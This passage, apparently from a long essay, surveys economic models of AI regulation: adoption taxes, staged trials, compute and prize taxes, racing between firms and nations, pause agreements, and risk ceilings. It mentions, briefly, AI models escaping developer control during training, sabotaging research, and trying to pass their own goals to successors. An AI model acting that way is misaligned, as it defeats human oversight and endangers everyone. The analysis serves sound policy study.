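where γ is the company's own share of the damages, again as a multiple of output. The company pays it for as long as it uses the new technology and no disaster has happened. In the sector just described, the tax starts at 99% of output. It falls to 42% after 20 quiet years and to 14% after 43 years, when the sector should switch. A sector with damages of twice its output, of which companies bear 1.4 times, would start at only 21%.

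Growing confidence that the technology is safe lowers the tax over time, while the technology's growing power to do harm raises it. The tax eventually falls to zero only if the arrival rate λ is higher than the technology's growth rate, so that people learn about the danger faster than it grows.

Setting such taxes requires detailed knowledge of every sector, which a government may not have. A uniform tax is easier to run, but it can't change the order in which sectors switch to AI. Suppose AI in social media could cause damage worth 5 times the sector's output, of which the platforms would bear an amount equal to output. In freight, the total is 2 times output and the companies bear 1.5 times. Freight should switch first because its total damage is smaller relative to output. Under any uniform tax, though, the platforms will switch first because they bear less damage relative to output,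 and a rate high enough to delay them would delay freight even longer. A uniform tax can reach the best outcome only if the sectors where AI could do the most damage to society are also the ones where it could do the most damage to the companies using it.

If sectors would adopt the new technology in the wrong order, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning it from the most dangerous ones until a set date and letting the others choose whether to use it. They prove that some such ban is always better than no policy, and they find that combining it with a uniform tax works better than either measure alone. They see a similar idea in the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI more strictly in "high risk" uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A government needs a rough idea of which uses are most dangerous, but not an exact estimate of the harm from each.

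### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which people discover harm only by using the technology. Wider use of a harmful technology then makes them more likely to discover the harm.

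His model has two periods. Suppose that in each period, full use brings $1 billion in benefits and, if the technology is harmful, causes $4 billion in damage. The technology has a 27% chance of being harmful, and the planner discounts the second period by 10%. Full use then loses $80 million per period on average, so a planner who could learn nothing would never allow it.

If the government can withdraw the technology, learning changes the best policy to letting everyone use it at once. Full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm. The planner accepts an expected loss of $80 million in return for a 73% chance of earning $1 billion safely in the second period. That chance is worth $657 million today.

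If the government can't withdraw it, full use loses $152 million over the two periods. The planner does best by allowing about 45% of full use, for an expected gain of $72 million. If no harm appears, the chance that the technology is harmful drops to 17%, and the rest of the economy can adopt it. If harm does appear, only 45% of the economy is stuck. A more optimistic planner who starts at 20% would have allowed full use without any chance to learn, but now holds it to about 69%. (These figures come from the model's payoffs. Some of the formulas printed in the January 2024 manuscript do not follow from them.)

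The comparison shows that the tax rate matters less than whether people can discover the harm without wide use and whether they can undo that use once they discover it. Laboratory tests work best for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory. They are less informative when the harm depends on how millions of people respond, as with a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first. People can learn from both tests and use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both in *Technology Speed Limits* and recommend a cap on growth that changes with the evidence.

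Gans also points out that a government can prepare for harm as well as try to detect it. Better cybersecurity, for example, makes an AI-assisted attack less damaging. But it also makes early warning less valuable, so if people learn about the dangers by using AI, spending on preparation weakens the case for releasing it quickly to expose problems.

### Developers who disagree with the regulator

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume that everyone agrees on the odds, but leading researchers don't. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the threat from AI, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a regulator should do when developers are sincerely more optimistic than society and keep their exact beliefs private.

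A regulator could tax developers on whatever harm their models cause. Suppose a release would create $10 billion in value, all of it for the developer, and the regulator sees a 10% chance of $200 billion in harm to other people. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the release would leave society $10 billion worse off on average. If the developer agrees about the odds, it expects a tax bill of $20 billion and holds the model back. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a tax on realised harm produces the best outcome whenever developers and the regulator agree about the risk and developers can pay the tax.

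Now suppose the developer thinks the chance of harm is only 2%. It expects to pay $4 billion in tax and make $6 billion in profit after tax, so it goes ahead. The tax is the right size, but the developer thinks it probably won't have to pay. Charging more than 2.5 times the actual harm would stop this developer. But it would also stop developers who judge the risk more accurately from releasing models whose benefits exceed their risks, and no multiple would deter a developer who sees no danger.

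The government could instead charge the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. A fee of $20 billion stops the release whatever the developer believes. In the economic model, a tax set this way leads to the right final choice between release and withdrawal, but it distorts the developer's earlier decision about how widely to test the AI.

The test here is a beta test, in which the developer releases the model to a limited number of users to find out how it behaves. Suppose each test user causes an expected net loss to society of $1,000, and the government sets the fee so that the developer bears exactly that loss. A favourable result would allow a full release worth $1 billion after tax. A larger test is more likely to produce a clear result, but each extra user raises the chance by less than the one before. The chance is 20% with 40,000 users, 40% with 160,000, and 100% with a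 million.

The regulator thinks a clear result would be favourable 40% of the time. By that estimate, the best test size for society is 40,000 users, which costs $40 million and has an expected benefit of $80 million (20% × 40% × $1 billion). The developer thinks a clear result would be favourable 80% of the time, so it prefers 160,000 users. At that size, the cost and the expected benefit to society are both $160 million, so society's expected net gain is zero.

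A fee that raised the developer's loss to $2,000 per test user would bring this developer back to 40,000 test users. But a developer who shared the regulator's view would then test on only 10,000, which is too few. The government needs a different fee for each belief, but it cannot observe beliefs. Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, because they could pay less by claiming to be pessimistic. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, similarly argues that the people who know most about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully. The best single fee is therefore a compromise that leads some developers to test too much and others too little.

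### Trial, then approval or withdrawal

Guerreiro and colleagues replace the fee with a limit on the number of users. The regulator first estimates whether the benefits of a full release would exceed the expected harm. If they would, the developer may release the model to everyone. If not, the developer may only run a trial, with a maximum number of users set by the regulator (40,000 in the example above). Based on the results, the regulator then approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator also orders a withdrawal if the trial reveals nothing, because its original estimate was that the benefits of a full release would not exceed the expected harm.

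The limit works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants a trial at least as large as the limit and runs one of exactly that size. A developer more pessimistic than the regulator might run a smaller trial than society would like, and a maximum size could not prevent that, but this is a minor problem for a regulator worried about reckless releases.

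A government could get the same result as a limit on the number of users by taxing away the revenue of any developer that departed from the prescribed number. Such a tax would work like a licence. The ordinary kind of tax, which charges the same amount for every user, fails in the model. The limit also still works if users fail to notice that an AI system is harming them, or if the developer could not afford a large tax bill.

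Regulators already use staged trials in other industries. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting companies test new financial products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. In AI, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before making it more widely available. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, many people doubted that a company would ever limit a release for this reason. Glasswing is an example of a company doing so, but it doesn't show that voluntary trials are enough. In the paper's model, developers left to themselves also run trials, but they run them on too many people and then release some AI systems that society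 would be better off without.

Gans is more favourable to taxes in a later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024). In its model, scientists divide their efforts between two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful, and people learn about the harm by using them. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Gans shows that taxes set in advance achieve the first best if nothing restricts how the government sets them. This is compatible with their own result because everyone in Gans's model starts with the same estimate of the danger, so a government can choose the right tax without guessing what developers privately expect. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the right tax depends on developers' expectations, which differ and are hidden.

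Gans also finds that making companies liable for harm works better than advance restrictions "in many scenarios". That conclusion, too, is more convincing if companies and regulators agree on how likely harm is, because a company that sees no danger won't expect to be sued. Guerreiro and colleagues reach much the same view of when each tool is appropriate. Liability and taxes on realised harm work well if developers know much more than regulators, roughly agree with them about the danger and can pay for the damage. Trials are better if the disagreement is large and hidden. Public arguments among AI researchers suggest that the disagreement is large, at least for the most extreme risks.

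### If the worst outcome is extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman based their starting probability of disaster partly on a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk. They doubled that figure to cover lesser kinds of misuse as well. But society survives the disaster in their model. Output falls, half of the affected sectors return to the old technology, and the planner goes on making decisions.

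At Jones's value for a year of life, extinction would cost about six times output each year, only a little more than the damages in Acemoglu and Lensman's worst sector. The main difficulty in applying their model to extinction is who suffers the damages. In the model, a disaster harms only the sectors that use the new technology, so a government that keeps 90% of the economy from adopting it also protects 90% of the economy. If the technology can kill everyone, people in the sectors that didn't adopt it die too, and a small rollout may be as deadly as a large one. A tax would then have to make the disaster less likely, and in this model slower adoption never does that.

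Measuring damages in output also means that money can make up for any loss at a constant rate. Acemoglu and Lensman note in a footnote that this may not hold for existential risk. Their planner is also risk-neutral, so an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich society as to a poor one. In Jones's work, this kind of assumption determined whether the planner accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a few per cent. Dropping risk neutrality would probably strengthen the case for waiting, because faster growth would matter less to people who were already rich. So the 40 and 60 years in the example are not a forecast of how long a government should hold back AI that could cause extinction.

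A more basic problem is that the model works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate. Otherwise the value of the future becomes infinite, so the example, which uses a discount rate of 4%, stops at 3.8% growth. The forecast from which Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates reaches 5.6% a year once the 2% trend is included, and one of the stricter markers of transformative AI is growth of 30% a year. A discount rate above 30% would make the formula work again, but it would also cut the value of anything ten years away by more than 90%. The finding that faster growth calls for more caution therefore comes from growth rates well below those that transformative AI might bring.

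Years without a disaster may also be much weaker evidence of safety than they are in the model. The belief falls from 20% to 8% in ten years only if the disaster could have struck at any time in those ten years. If AI instead becomes dangerous only above some level of ability that no system has yet reached, ten years without a disaster are no evidence about the danger, and the belief should stay at 20%. A government that lowered its tax after each year without a disaster would then be lowering it as systems approached the dangerous level.

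Gans's argument for rapid use applies even more narrowly. He considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern future systems. In his model, discovering harm through use is acceptable because the harm lasts for one period and the government can then respond. Discovering it this way is useless if the first sign of harm is everyone's death, because no one would be left to respond.

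Trials do better because they start small, but a small trial is unlikely to reveal a rare failure. Suppose one user in a million would set off a catastrophe, whether by accident or on purpose. A trial with 40,000 users would have only a 4% chance of including such a person, while a release to 100 million users would include about 100. The regulator could run a flawless trial, approve the model in good faith and still be almost certain to cause the catastrophe. A larger trial would be more likely to reveal the problem, but only by setting off the catastrophe itself.

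Guerreiro and colleagues consider what happens if nobody can reverse a release. A trial then has no value, and the regulator should allow the model if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. This decision depends entirely on the regulator's initial estimate. Under their rule, the regulator does not have to know what developers believe, but it still needs a sound estimate of the danger. The "best outcome" in their model is best according to that estimate. If the estimate is far too low, a regulator following the rule will approve a disastrous release.

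Staged release is still a sensible policy for harms that grow with the number of users and leave time for a response, such as fraud, manipulation, some forms of cybercrime, and many catastrophes short of extinction. Limiting the number of users may come too late to prevent extinction, because a model could escape its developer's control during training or internal use, before an adoption tax or a trial applies.

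## Taxing compute when firms and countries are racing

A tax on compute would apply earlier than a trial or an adoption tax, because a company needs chips to train a model long before anyone outside the company can use it. The revenue could also fund safety research, and Jones ends his paper on safety budgets by asking whether governments should tax graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, for this purpose. Whether such a tax would make people safer depends on how racing companies and countries respond to it. In some models of these races, a compute tax slows the race but makes its result more dangerous.

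### What a government could tax

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate the people it harms, and to fund regulators. Taxes are also easier to enact and administer than new safety rules because governments already know how to assess, collect and audit them, and the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

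Most American proposals focus on revenue, jobs or local costs. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use. None of these measures would charge a company more for building a more dangerous model.

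Four possible tax bases come up most often, and each leaves something out:

| Tax base | What the tax reaches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Every new data centre in the country, whatever its owner uses it for | Chips already in use, data centres abroad, and better algorithms that get more out of each chip |
| Training compute | The development of new models | Internal use of finished models, and training abroad |
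| Tokens sold | Paid use by final customers, even if the model runs abroad | Training, research, internal use, and models that customers run on their own machines |
| Profits | Companies that already make money from AI | Companies that lose money while they race, and profits moved to low-tax countries |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually bill customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage tax on those bills. Cloud companies would check the token counts. Each country would tax the AI use within its borders, so countries without their own data centres would also receive revenue.

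Irwin and colleagues want to replace lost wage tax revenue and limit inequality, so they try to disturb AI development as little as possible. They would tax only final consumption, exempting AI that one business sells to another, and they consider a tax on computing operations riskier for innovation than a tax on tokens. A government worried about extinction would see these choices as defects. A token tax does not apply to a model that escapes during training. It might even lead companies to shift some chips from serving customers to building more capable models, because it lowers what they earn from customers but not what they gain from a better model.

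### What a chip levy would raise

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A 10% levy on that spending would raise $72.5 billion if the companies did not change their plans. That is about a quarter of the minimum that Jones considers justified in most cases, which is 1% of US GDP, or roughly $280 billion. A levy of 0.14% would cover the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package.

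Companies would probably buy less if they had to pay more. If the four firms capped their total spending at $725 billion, including the tax, a 10% levy would raise $66 billion and leave $659 billion for data centres. Raising $280 billion would require a rate of 63% and leave only $445 billion. The $725 billion includes buildings and equipment that have little to do with AI, and excludes spending by every other company that buys chips.

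AI companies might not bear a tax on chips at all. Suppose a chipmaker sells everything it can produce at $40,000 a chip, and buyers will pay no more. With a 10% tax, it has to cut its price to about $36,400 so that buyers still pay $40,000 in total. The chipmaker loses the revenue that the government gains, and just as many chips reach the data centres. This case is plausible, because Anthropic has stated that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, as Gan notes in his paper on safety research. The tax would then be a good way to raise money but would not slow AI down. Over several years, though, chipmakers can change how much they produce, so more of the tax would fall on AI companies and their customers.

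Long contracts would also delay any effect of a compute tax on the speed of AI development. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A company can't cancel such commitments when a tax takes effect. A tax announced well in advance might speed up purchases, because buyers would try to get their chips before it began.

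### The same chip can do safety research

A Pigouvian tax should rise with harm, but a chip that trains a dangerous model can be used for safety research the next day. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A flat tax on chips raises the cost of every use by the same proportion, so it gives a company no reason to move chips from capability research to safety research.

Gan asks where extra compute for safety should come from. In his example, a company uses 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety. Over 18 months, its models go from automating software engineering for AI to surpassing human scientists in every field. If a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had in that period, it can raise the safety share to almost 15%. If the company does more of the safety work early, the chance of catastrophe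 falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk version. Early work helps more because what researchers learn also protects against later, more capable models.

The regulator could instead take the compute from capability research. That would slow progress and give safety researchers more time, so each unit of compute moved to safety would reduce the cumulative hazard by 25% more. But customers would also wait longer for the finished model. Gan finds that the compute should come from customers if the company can switch its research chips to serving them as soon as the research is finished, because customers then lose a great deal from a delay. If customers can't use those chips, some of the compute should come from capability research too. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. When the research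 share is that large, taking compute from research is the better choice in Gan's model even if customers could use every chip afterwards.

This favours a higher tax on capability research than on running models for customers, and no tax on safety research. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, so a government could tax training more heavily. Exempting safety research would be much harder, because it often involves training models too.

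*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) instead proposes a tax credit to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. It also proposes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. A credit would give companies a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. At a hypothetical rate of 20%, a company that relabelled $1 billion of research would gain $200 million. A government can avoid this problem by funding independent researchers directly, though they would still need chips.

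A compute tax, like the advance fee in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, affects even developers who see no danger. But a chip count is only a rough basis for setting the tax rate.

### When fewer resources make a race safer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in safety makes doom less likely if the firm reaches AGI first, but it slows the firm down and so lowers its chance of getting there first. When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

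In their model, the arrival of AGI is on average good for the firms, even after allowing for doom, if there are fewer than a critical number of them. When there are more, AGI is on average bad for them, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. She said a firm that drops out will still suffer in a catastrophe caused by the others, so it may as well try to win.

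Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But the effect on the chance of doom when AGI arrives changes direction at the critical number. A simplified race with invented numbers has the same property. The chance of doom equals the share of its resources that the winning firm put into speed. If the AGI is safe, the winner gets a prize and the others get nothing. If it isn't, every firm loses an amount equal to the prize. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. If every firm chooses its best split, the results are:

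| Number of firms | Average result for each firm when AGI arrives | Chance of doom | Chance of doom with ten times the resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Gain | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | Neither gain nor loss | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | Loss | 26.7% | 28.2% |

With two firms and few resources, each firm has a 50% chance of winning, and 76% of wins are safe. Each firm's average gain is therefore 38% of the prize, and its average loss from doom is 24%. With five firms, the average gain falls to 15% of the prize and the average loss rises to 27%.

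More resources can shift firms toward safety or toward speed, depending on whether they want AGI sooner or later. When AGI is good for the firms on average, they want it soon, which gives them one reason to choose speed over safety. With ten times the resources, it arrives in about 2 years instead of 21, so impatience matters less and the firms choose more safety. When there are five firms, AGI harms them on average, so each has a reason to hold back to delay it. If more resources bring AGI within months anyway, holding back delays it very little, so they put more into speed.

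A compute tax takes resources away from firms, which delays AGI in every case. It also makes AGI safer if five firms are racing, but more dangerous if only two are. In the simplified race, the effect on safety reverses when the number of firms passes two plus the ratio of the prize to the loss. That threshold is four if the prize is twice the loss, and between two and three if the loss is twice the prize. The actual threshold is uncertain because nobody has measured how the heads of AI companies weigh the prize against their own deaths.

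Dziuda therefore suggests that governments may do better to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. In the model, a cautious public AI project would also help, because private firms would respond by becoming more careful. Both ideas would put very powerful technology in fewer hands, which carries dangers that a model of speed and safety leaves out.

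In another model, from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), when competitors are alike, more expensive compute improves safety only if having less compute reduces performance more than it reduces safety. For example, if halving a company's compute halves its AI's performance but reduces safety by only 30%, the AI becomes safer relative to its power. If those two effects are swapped, it becomes more dangerous. In the same model, subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often makes everyone less safe.

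### Taxing the winner's prize

In these models, taking longer to build a safe AGI doesn't make it any safer. Delay is worth more if researchers keep learning how to control AI in the meantime, as in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In its example, three companies race through the same 18-month period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of compute they devote to capability research according to their joint interest, the period would lengthen to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

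A modest compute tax achieves very little here. Suppose a 10% tax makes each company buy 9% fewer chips. Because research speed depends on the square root of compute, and compute doubles every six months, the period lasts about 18.5 months instead of 18. Each company could avoid even this delay by raising the share of its chips used for capability research from 50% to 55%, leaving fewer for its customers. Companies in the model would do this because the model leaves out revenue from customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably make up only part of the lost research.

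The model traces the race mainly to the prize. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by enough. With N companies, the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what all the companies together stand to gain. With three companies, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The first term is then 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so each company demands a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points of hazard. Under a common rule nobody can get ahead, each company counts the danger to all of them, and a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

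An ordinary tax on profits leaves this formula unchanged. If the government takes 30% from the winner and 30% from everyone else, the prize is still half of what is at stake, and racing is just as attractive as before. The tax has to fall on the extra amount that goes to the winner. In the example the prize is three times what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. A tax of two thirds on the prize cuts π to a quarter and the required reduction to 4.5 points. The effects on the race are large:

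| Policy | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax, or the same tax rate on winners and losers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Tax of two thirds on the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Tax of 100% on the prize | 0.3% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures depend on an assumption about why companies race. Gan chose κ so that companies in the model would put half their compute into capability research, so the prize accounts for whatever part of that share discounting and shared danger can't explain. If real companies race for another reason, such as a belief that they will build AI more safely than their rivals, taxing the prize will have less effect. The prize also matters less when AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, eliminating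 the contest for the prize closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the example above.

The economist Kaushik Basu has proposed a special tax on extreme wealth, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. Writing in Mint, an Indian newspaper, he argued in 2026 that a few very rich people might use their control of AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship. Basu isn't trying to slow the race, but if the founders of AI companies knew that such a tax was coming, winning would be worth less to them personally. A windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, could have a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the same kind of race, in which each company cuts safety to improve its chance of winning and so pushes the others to do the same.

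Both ideas require the government to collect after someone has won. A company that has just built the world's most powerful AI may be able to resist a tax collector. If its founders expect this from the start, the promise of a future tax won't slow them now. The winner also gains power or fame, which a government cannot tax. Investors would object long before the tax was due, because they have paid for data centres expecting large profits.

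### A tax that stops at the border

A country that taxes compute can lose both the data centres and the revenue. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to countries with lower taxes. If a 10% tax adds $1 billion to the cost of a $10 billion data centre, and building abroad would add only $400 million, the company will build abroad. Driving out a polluting factory at least gives a country cleaner air, but driving out a data centre doesn't protect it from an AI that could kill everyone, because that AI is as dangerous to the country wherever it runs.

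Collecting a tax where people use AI solves part of this problem. A company that wants American customers has to pay an American token tax no matter where its computers are. But the tax doesn't apply to training, which a company can do almost anywhere. Governments may also welcome the business that their neighbours drive away. Lancieri's *AI regulation* examines how countries and companies use regulation to protect their own interests.

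When countries are racing, even the fear of extinction may not slow them. In *The Suicide Region*, a version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are both spending faster when investment theory usually recommends waiting if the outcome is very uncertain. Tan's answer is that waiting protects neither country from the other's mistakes.

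In an example with invented numbers, two countries race to build AGI. The first to build it gains 100 if all goes well, and the second gains nothing. Whoever builds it, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000. Going first is worth −120 on average (80% of 100, minus 20% of 1,000), while letting the rival go first is worth −200. Both countries would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each prefers going first to going second. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the averages would be −1,920 and −2,000, and going first would still be better by 80.

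Tan concludes that the warning from a smaller disaster wouldn't slow the race as long as the winner still takes everything. He considers two changes that would slow it. One is to make the country that goes first bear more of the cost. In the example, a charge of more than 80 on that country would make waiting the better choice. The other is to give the loser a share of the gains. If the loser received 60 whenever all went well, the advantage of going first would fall from 80 to 32. A government could impose such a charge on its own companies but not on a rival power.

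The catastrophe can be left out of the comparison only because it is equally likely whoever goes first. If a country could cut the chance from 20% to 10% by going first and proceeding slowly and carefully, it would have as much reason not to rush as to go first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the claim that racing is always the better choice for each country, arguing that racing sacrifices safety, that winning may be worth less than people think, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. Basu likewise thinks the United States should seek an agreement with China, but sees no reason to go at full speed if it fails to get one.

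How much a country risks by slowing down alone depends on how its rival makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader's work, so when the leader slows down, the follower slows down too. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs a year to catch up. The leader can stay ahead indefinitely while using less than 1% of its compute for capability research, so it could tax compute heavily without losing its lead. But the one-year figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan infers the 81% from it. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

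### Agreeing to slow down together

If both countries charged the same tax, companies would have no reason to move from one to the other, and neither country would fall behind by collecting it. The countries could go further by pausing capability research together while safety research continues. In Gan's model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year, and 27% if both pause for a year. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last two years, which lowers the chance to 7%. The leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than a year.

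All these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country has built its most advanced AI, perhaps because it can then protect the world from other systems. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, the follower still poses a risk after the leader has finished, and the chance of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause is 79%. Racing would then carry a risk above 80%, so the pause still helps, but most of the danger remains.

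An agreement to pause must also deter cheating. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it starts racing again and both get 1. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because cheating then yields about 2.5 on average (32% of 1 plus 68% of 3.2), no more than keeping the agreement. But at that detection rate, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time.

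Deterring cheating becomes more expensive as a pause goes on, because both countries keep buying chips and a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. At first, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it needs less than six, so inspectors have to find evidence more quickly. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain an agreement. The payoffs and costs are invented, so these dates are not forecasts.

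A compute tax might help sustain an agreement between two countries even if it does little to slow a race between companies. If both countries taxed new chips heavily enough to slow the growth of their compute, cheating would stay slow for longer and the agreement could last longer. Tax records would also give inspectors a list of large buyers to check against what they found in data centres.

Rival powers have accepted intrusive checks before. *Who Can Say No?* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987. Amodei, however, considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement on AI unlikely. A tax-rate agreement would be easier to evade than a missile limit, because a government could tax chips at the agreed rate and secretly return the money to its AI companies as subsidies. Inspectors would have to count chips as well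 as check tax receipts.

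## A monthly ceiling on catastrophe risk

A government could cap the risk of catastrophe directly by setting the highest chance of catastrophe that a developer may run in any month. Taxes on chips and limits on users act on things that are easier to measure. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed such a cap in August 2026, using 1% existential risk per company per month as an example. The forecasters developed the ideas in less than a week and call them tentative. The proposal came a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development.

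Under the proposal, several outside organisations would have the same access to each frontier developer's systems as its employees have, and each would estimate the risk from the developer's operations over a coming period. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every developer, and require the developer to stay below the ceiling. The developer could choose how to do this, for example by slowing down, using a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model that had tried to pass its own goals on to its successor.

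The 1% comes from a chain of guesses. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe over 18 months at 75%, the figure Gan uses in his work on safety compute. It supposes that the ceiling would cut this to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together produce a 42% chance, close to that estimate. But the ceiling works partly by slowing companies down. If the period stretched to 30 months, the same 1% would produce a 59% chance, and each company's average monthly risk would have to fall below 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

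Even a 1% monthly risk is reckless by the standards of other industries, as the forecasters admit. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash.

The ceiling is the last of four options, which the AI Futures Project would introduce roughly in order of difficulty, choosing either the second or the third:

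| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | Companies can prepare training data for later |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the delay comes early, while models are still weak |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide which uses count as AI research |
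| Risk ceiling | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors must put a number on the risk |

The compute floors would partly deter companies from relabelling capability research as safety research, because companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that relabelled its research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The lag is useful because it temporarily keeps the newest models, which may be able to sabotage research, from working on their successors.

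### Fixing the cost or fixing the risk

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways of controlling an activity when the regulator doesn't know what control will cost. A tax fixes the price of each unit of harm and lets the amount vary, while a limit fixes the amount and lets the cost vary.

Suppose a developer runs a 4% risk each month, and each further cut costs more than the last. If safety is easy, the cost of removing another percentage point rises by $2 billion with every point already gone. If safety is hard, it rises by $6 billion. The regulator thinks the two cases are equally likely, and considers either a tax of $6 billion per percentage point or a ceiling of 2%:

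| Policy | Risk if safety is easy | Risk if safety is hard | Cost of safety if easy | Cost of safety if hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax | 1% | 3% | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| Ceiling | 2% | 2% | $4 billion | $12 billion |

The average risk is 2% under both policies, but safety costs $6 billion on average under the tax and $8 billion under the ceiling. If every point of risk is equally bad, the tax is better. If the harm rises steeply above 2%, the ceiling is better. In Weitzman's own version, uncertainty shifts the whole marginal cost curve up or down, and the advantage of a tax over a limit is

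σ² × (c − b) / 2c²,

where σ² is the variance of that shift, c is how steeply the marginal cost of control rises, and b is how steeply its marginal benefit falls.

Applied to extinction, the rule seems to favour a tax. Raising the chance of extinction from 3% to 4% adds as many expected deaths as raising it from 1% to 2%, so b is zero. However, a tax that matched the harm would be impossible to pay. At $10 million a life, one percentage point of extinction risk costs Americans alone about $33 trillion, so the tax would work as a ban. A more modest tax would probably fall on compute, and the danger may jump once models pass some level of ability. If it does, the benefit of using less compute changes steeply around that level, and a limit is better.

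Both tools go wrong when safety turns out to be harder than the regulator expected. Companies pay the tax and run more risk, whereas a ceiling makes them wait, perhaps for years. The added risk under the tax is more dangerous than the delay under the ceiling, unless waiting is itself dangerous or lets a careless rival take the lead.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

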